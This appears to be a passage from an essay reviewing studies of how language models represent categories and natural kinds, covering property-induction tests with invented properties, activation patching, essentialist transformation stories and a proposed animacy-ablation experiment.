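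Some questions should have "no" as the correct answer, such as "Is a dog unable to breathe?" Otherwise, a direction that only made "no" more likely after words about life would seem to support the inference.

Familiar facts are also a weak test because a model may have stored "dogs breathe" as a separate fact, and so can answer correctly without inferring anything from animacy. Psychologists avoid this problem by using invented properties, such as being "daxable". A model that is told dogs are daxable can't have learned from its training text whether corgis are, so it has to rely on how corgis are related to dogs.

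### Daxable dogs and corgis

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, gave questions of this kind to four chat models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Gemma 2. Each prompt stated that one category was daxable and asked whether another was too.

The nouns came from a database of everyday objects. In 2,016 pairs, the second noun belonged to the category named by the first, as corgis belong to dogs, and in another 2,016 it didn't. For each category, half of the non-members were the most similar ones available and half were the least similar. For "bird", a bee and a gazelle counted as similar and a cabinet as dissimilar. Rodriguez and colleagues built one set of 4,032 pairs using a measure of similarity based on how people use words in text, and another using a measure based on which of three objects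 people pick as the odd one out.

The models gave the right answer for 79 to 90 per cent of the pairs. They also preferred "no" in 83 to 98 per cent of cases where the question was about a different property from the one in the premise, so their answers didn't depend only on whether the nouns belonged together. But 79 per cent is only slightly better than a model would do by answering "yes" unless the two nouns were very dissimilar. That model would be right about nearly all the members and half of the non-members, or about 75 per cent of the pairs.

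The difficult pairs give better evidence that category membership matters. On average, the models mostly leaned towards "yes" for members dissimilar to their category. They seldom leaned towards "yes" for similar non-members, although Llama 3 did with the measure based on people's choices.

Similarity also mattered, correlating with the probability of "yes" at between 0.26 and 0.68. Even a model that relied only on membership would show part of this correlation, because the least similar pairs are all non-members. Its correlation would be about 0.43 if the closest non-members were as similar to the category as its members are. Comparing only members avoids this problem, and the models still extended the property more readily to similar members than to dissimilar ones.

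Steven Sloman found in 1998 that people also extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, while agreeing that both are birds. Han, Ransom and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models*, compared people with two models on eleven patterns of this sort. GPT-4 reproduced all but people's tendency to find an argument from flies to bees weaker when it also mentions orangutans. A direction that encodes similarity as well as membership could therefore belong to a concept much like ours, but it would fit poorly with the definitional theory, on which all members are equal.

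### Which subspace carries the inference

Rodriguez and colleagues then used alignment search to look for the part of the activations that carries the inference. They hypothesized that the model decides whether the second noun is a kind of the first, checks whether the two properties match, and answers "yes" only if both are true. If so, patching the first decision from a prompt about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should change the answer from "no" to "yes".

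| Measure, with the range across the four models | Similarity from word use | Similarity from people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Share of correct answers without patching | 0.84–0.90 | 0.79–0.85 |
| Correlation of "yes" with similarity | 0.26–0.42 | 0.59–0.68 |
| Patching accuracy on mixed pairs | 0.86–0.90 | 0.80–0.85 |
| Patching accuracy on difficult pairs | 0.81–0.85 | 0.63–0.67 |

Patching worked best around the end of the second noun, at about layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in the larger Gemma model. It had little effect at the first noun. As a control, Rodriguez and colleagues ran the search with the unrelated words "chart" and "view" in place of "yes" and "no", and accuracy was always lower.

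The difficult pairs were dissimilar members and similar non-members. Accuracy fell on these pairs even though the search had trained on a balanced mixture. When it trained only on similar members and dissimilar non-members, where membership and similarity predict the same answer, the subspaces it found did much worse on the difficult pairs, so they relied more on similarity. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that membership and similarity are fundamentally entangled in the models.

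"Fundamentally" is too strong. The score counts any error in reasoning about categories as a failure of the patch. If the models answer the difficult pairs less accurately without patching, the score would fall even for a patch that isolated exactly what they use. Comparing each patched answer with the model's unpatched answer for the pair that supplied the patch would be fairer. And if one subspace mixes two kinds of information, another might still separate them.

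The result also concerns a relation between two nouns, not the concept ANIMAL, so the same patch should work for tools and hammers. One could test whether animacy supports the inference by telling the model that animals are daxable, asking whether corgis are, and ablating the animacy direction at "corgis". If it does, the model should become less likely to answer "yes", but it should still infer that hammers are daxable when told that tools are.

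### Properties that spread through an invented taxonomy

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the alignment search. The nearest follow-up, *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, October 2026), studies how such inferences develop during training. The researchers invented eight entities with names like "ruper" and "bisder" and arranged them in a tree, with entities on the same branch sharing invented properties. For 5,000 training steps, the researchers mixed sentences about these entities into the ordinary training text of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

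One further property $P$ appeared in the text with only one entity. Sobotka and colleagues measured how strongly the models expected it of that entity's nearest relative $E$, compared with properties $C_i$ that they had seen only with entities from other categories:

$$\text{advantage} = \log p(P \mid E) - \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_i \log p(C_i \mid E)$$

The advantage was positive, so a property learned for one entity spread more within the category than across categories. When Sobotka and colleagues left out the shared properties, the advantage disappeared. Clustering the activations of a model with a billion parameters reproduced the tree perfectly after the model had trained on the invented facts, but not before. Larger models showed a weaker advantage after the same amount of training, perhaps because they memorised the individual facts more quickly.

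This study shows that next-word prediction can produce inferences that follow categories, but not whether those inferences depend on category membership or on similarity. Entities on the same branch are similar because they share properties, and sharing those properties is all that makes them members of the same category. Giving entities from different branches many superficial properties in common would separate membership from similarity. Sobotka and colleagues also didn't intervene on the activations, so something other than the clusters might produce the inferences.

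### The raccoon and the coffeepot

Concepts of natural kinds also support the inference that a thing can remain what it is even when its appearance changes completely. In experiments that the psychologist Frank Keil published in 1989, children heard about a raccoon that doctors had operated on until it looked like a skunk. Kindergarten children tended to say it was now a skunk, but older children and adults usually say it is still a raccoon. When the story was about a coffeepot remade into a bird feeder, children of all ages accepted that it was now a bird feeder.

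Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony proposed in 1989 that people believe things have essences, underlying natures that make them what they are. They called this psychological essentialism. Gelman (2025), in *Childhood Essentialism*, describes the essence as a placeholder. People assume that something inside a tiger makes it a tiger, even if they have no idea what it is. Biology doesn't support this belief, since members of a species don't all share an identical inner property.

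According to Gelman, by the age of four or five, children expect a rabbit raised by monkeys to prefer carrots to bananas, and they think a dog without its insides couldn't bark. They also deny that a porcupine altered to look like a cactus is a cactus. They don't reliably deny that a raccoon can become a skunk until they are seven or eight. This difference suggests that children find it easier to look past appearance when a change would cross the boundary between animals and other things. An animacy direction might matter for changes of that kind.

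These beliefs don't always occur together. Children aged six to eight who learn that a characteristic is inborn don't infer that it can't change. So a single direction in a model probably doesn't represent everything that psychologists call essentialism.

Some researchers also doubt that people classify things by their insides. David Rose and Shaun Nichols described a bee that scientists had altered to look like a spider. People still called it a bee if it went on making honey, but a spider if it now spun webs. On this view, people treat a thing's purpose as its essence, for animals as well as artefacts.

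### Language models and transformation stories

In *You are what you're for*, Zhang, She and colleagues gave stories from earlier psychological studies to a small version of GPT-3 and to BLOOM, an open model from 2022. On Keil's stories, GPT-3 agreed with the majority of people 49 per cent of the time and BLOOM 42 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing between two options. Agreement rose to 91 per cent for GPT-3 and 68 per cent for BLOOM on stories in which an animal came to look and act like another, but people also say that the animal in these stories has changed kind.

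Zhang and colleagues then wrote new stories for a larger version of GPT-3. In one, scientists try to turn a chicken into a worm. The result looks like a chicken but helps decompose organic matter and lays no eggs. Changing what a thing was for made the model about 80 percentage points more likely to give it the new name, while changing its appearance added 11. In other stories, changing what it was made of added 46 points. When the stories varied all three, purpose outweighed material by 74 points for artefacts and 59 for living things, but by only 7 for non-living natural things such as lightning.

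Zhang and colleagues infer that the model categorises by essence, and that language alone may be enough to pass on essentialist beliefs. A simpler explanation is that "produces eggs" is strongly associated with "chicken". They had asked GPT-3 itself what each thing was for, which would have favoured such associations. However, the stories also named the category when describing appearance ("looked like a chicken"), and the model still gave appearance less weight. A better test would use a purpose made up for the story, which the model could not already associate with the category.

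Both models are long out of date. Newer models may well answer that Keil's raccoon is still a raccoon, but many textbooks in their training data contain that answer, so it would be weak evidence about how they reason. All of this evidence comes only from models' answers, and there seems to be no published experiment in which researchers intervened on a model's activations while it processed a transformation story.

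### When a mop is still a mop

*Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (Musker and Pavlick, 2023) is the best behavioural test for artefact words. It follows a theory that connects the word "mop" to four things: why someone made the object, what the user wants, how the object is built and what the user does with it. The last two are the immediate causes of a dry floor, so they should matter more than the first two. If a story describes someone pressing a cloth on a stick against a spill, it should hardly matter whether anyone intended the object as a mop.

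An earlier study with people confirmed most of this for mops, pencils and whistles. Musker and Pavlick gave the models the same stories, each with at most one of the four factors changed. In one story, plastic bags replace the cloth at the end of the stick. The questions were whether the object was a mop, whether the story illustrated what a mop is for, and whether the floor would be dry.

GPT-4's pattern of answers correlated with the human pattern at 0.88 for yes-or-no answers and 0.92 on a seven-point scale. GPT-3's correlations were 0.81 and 0.67. Correlation is a rather forgiving measure, since GPT-3 reached 0.81 despite getting the order of importance right in only four of six comparisons. The order is more informative, and GPT-4 reproduced it. Like people, it treated structure as the most important factor for the name.

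Origin matters less for artifacts than for natural kinds. A raccoon's origin outweighs its present appearance when we decide what it is, but a mop's origin counts for little once we know how it is built. A model with both concepts should therefore use different information for each, and one could test whether an animacy direction helps the model select that information. We can't tell from Musker and Pavlick's results, and they hesitate to infer human-like processing from a model's success on tests designed for people.

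### Tests based on Fodor's criteria

Fodor required representations to have causal powers. Goldstein and Levinstein explain that he also required reasoning with representations to follow patterns familiar from everyday psychology. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) turns several of his criteria into pass-or-fail tests. The networks it tested processed images, so the results are only indirect evidence about language models.

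The images belonged to 18 classes with invented names such as "dax". Layout, shape and outline defined each class, so a dax might be a horizontal row of ovals with clean edges. Lovering and Pavlick trained linear classifiers on the networks' output to recognise the classes and, separately, each defining property. They then tried to remove one property at a time.

| Test | What a network has to do | Result |
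|---|---|---|
| Grounding | change its label when a defining property of the image changes | about 98 per cent correct; pretrained networks still reached 75 per cent when colour was a misleading clue |
| Types | let one detector recognise "oval" in classes it wasn't trained on | about 75 per cent correct or better |
| Modularity | keep shape and outline detectable after the removal of layout | mostly passed |
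| Causality | stop distinguishing layouts after the removal of layout | all five networks failed |

After the removal, the detector for layout no longer worked, but the classifier for the 18 classes still distinguished layouts far better than chance. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network might represent "dax" as a single symbol alongside its parts, and that the label might depend only on that symbol. This would resemble Fodor's view of the concepts that single words express. A model could likewise have both ANIMATE and CAT without using ANIMATE when it applies CAT.

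The other explanation is that the removal was incomplete. Lovering and Pavlick's main results come from a single round of a method that removes directions a linear classifier can use. A detector that relies on one of those directions will almost inevitably fail afterward, while another classifier can use whatever information remains. Further rounds damaged every property, including those the researchers wanted to preserve. So the test couldn't establish whether the parts cause the label.

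### Steering towards similarity of kind

If a direction represents what makes things the same kind, steering along it should also change which things a model treats as alike. *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 46 roughly round things, all plants or artefacts. People and two Gemma 2 models judged which of two things was more similar to a third, either in kind or in size. For example, an orange is closer to a pumpkin in kind but to a tennis ball in size.

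Without steering, the models favoured kind over size. Studdiford and colleagues turned each set of judgements into a map with similar things close together. The map from one model's neutral judgements accounted for 50 per cent of the variation in the human map for kind and 2 per cent of the variation in the human map for size. Telling a model which dimension to use changed its choices more effectively than any intervention on its activations, including steering with a difference of means.

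None of the methods made the models' maps match people's well, even when a prompt made the answers accurate. Studdiford and colleagues think this is because people who judge size are still influenced by kind, whereas a well-prompted model can ignore it. If so, the cleanest direction for kind wouldn't give the most human-like concept. Since steering failed here, a researcher who steers a model on animacy and sees no change in its answer should check whether stating the change in words alters it. Otherwise, it's unclear whether the model can draw the inference at all.

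### An experiment with cats, raccoons and coffeepots

These pieces fit together into an experiment that an ordinary laboratory could run on open models. The researcher first fits an animacy direction on balanced nouns, including animals, people, statues and objects that come alive in stories, and checks it on new ones. The stories then fall into five groups:

- an ordinary cat called Tibby;
- a Tibby who turns out to be the only robot among cats;
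- a world in which all cats have always been robots;
- a raccoon that surgeons make look like a skunk;
- a coffeepot that someone remakes into a bird feeder.

Each group needs many versions with unfamiliar animals and objects, because Putnam's and Keil's examples are famous. The stories should mention the thing again after the discovery or the operation, and the intervention should apply at that later mention.

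At that point the researcher ablates the direction, adds it, or makes a change of the same size along a random direction. In another condition, the researcher states the change in words ("this cat is not alive"). The questions cover what the thing is, whether it breathes, whether it can die, whether it can have offspring, and several unrelated facts. The last set of questions is about invented properties, such as whether Tibby is daxable if animals are.

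The table gives the prediction for each theory if the direction really represents animacy and the ablation leaves no second copy.

| Theory | Ablating animacy in an ordinary cat | Adding animacy to robot cats |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions (Katz) | it is no longer a cat, whatever its other features | they become cats if they meet the other conditions |
| Prototypes (Rosch) | it is a less typical cat, but may still be one | they become more typical cats |
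| Conceptual spaces and state-space semantics (Gärdenfors, Churchland) | toys and robots become its nearest neighbours | living animals become their nearest neighbours |
| Conceptual role (Block) | "breathes", "can die" and the invented property fail together | these conclusions return together |
| Possession conditions (Peacocke) | only the few required inferences fail | only those return |
| Graded centrality (Sloman) | more of its other features fail than after the removal of whiskers | more features return than after the addition of whiskers |
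| Atomism (Fodor) | it can remain a cat; lost conclusions are lost beliefs | new conclusions are new beliefs |
| Inferentialism (Brandom) | the meaning changes only if the norms for using "cat" do | the same |
| Reference to samples (Putnam) | it remains a cat | they were cats already |

Psychological essentialism makes a separate prediction about the other two groups of stories. A raccoon and a skunk are equally animate, so animacy alone gives no reason to prefer either name. But if the direction helps the model treat something as a natural kind, ablating it should make the model treat the raccoon more like the coffeepot. Suppose the unaltered model gives "raccoon" a probability of 0.9 after the operation and "coffeepot" a probability of 0.2 after the remaking. If "raccoon" fell to 0.4 when the researcher ablated the animacy direction, and "coffeepot" rose to 0.7 when the researcher added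 it, that would be evidence that the direction influences which changes of appearance the model ignores. The probabilities of words for size or colour shouldn't change in either story.

Some of the predictions overlap. Block and Fodor could both accept that ablation removes "can die" and leaves "cat". They would disagree only about whether the concept or the beliefs had changed, so no result in the table can distinguish their views. Testing Fodor's view requires checking separately whether the same direction recurs in negations and conditionals.

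If ablation changes nothing but the condition that states the change in words ("this cat is not alive") removes the conclusions, the model can draw the inference, but not through that direction alone. The model may have a second copy of the information, or the direction may fit isolated nouns but not stories. The circuits in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* transferred unevenly even between short sentences, so the researcher should also fit a direction on a separate set of stories before rejecting the hypothesis.
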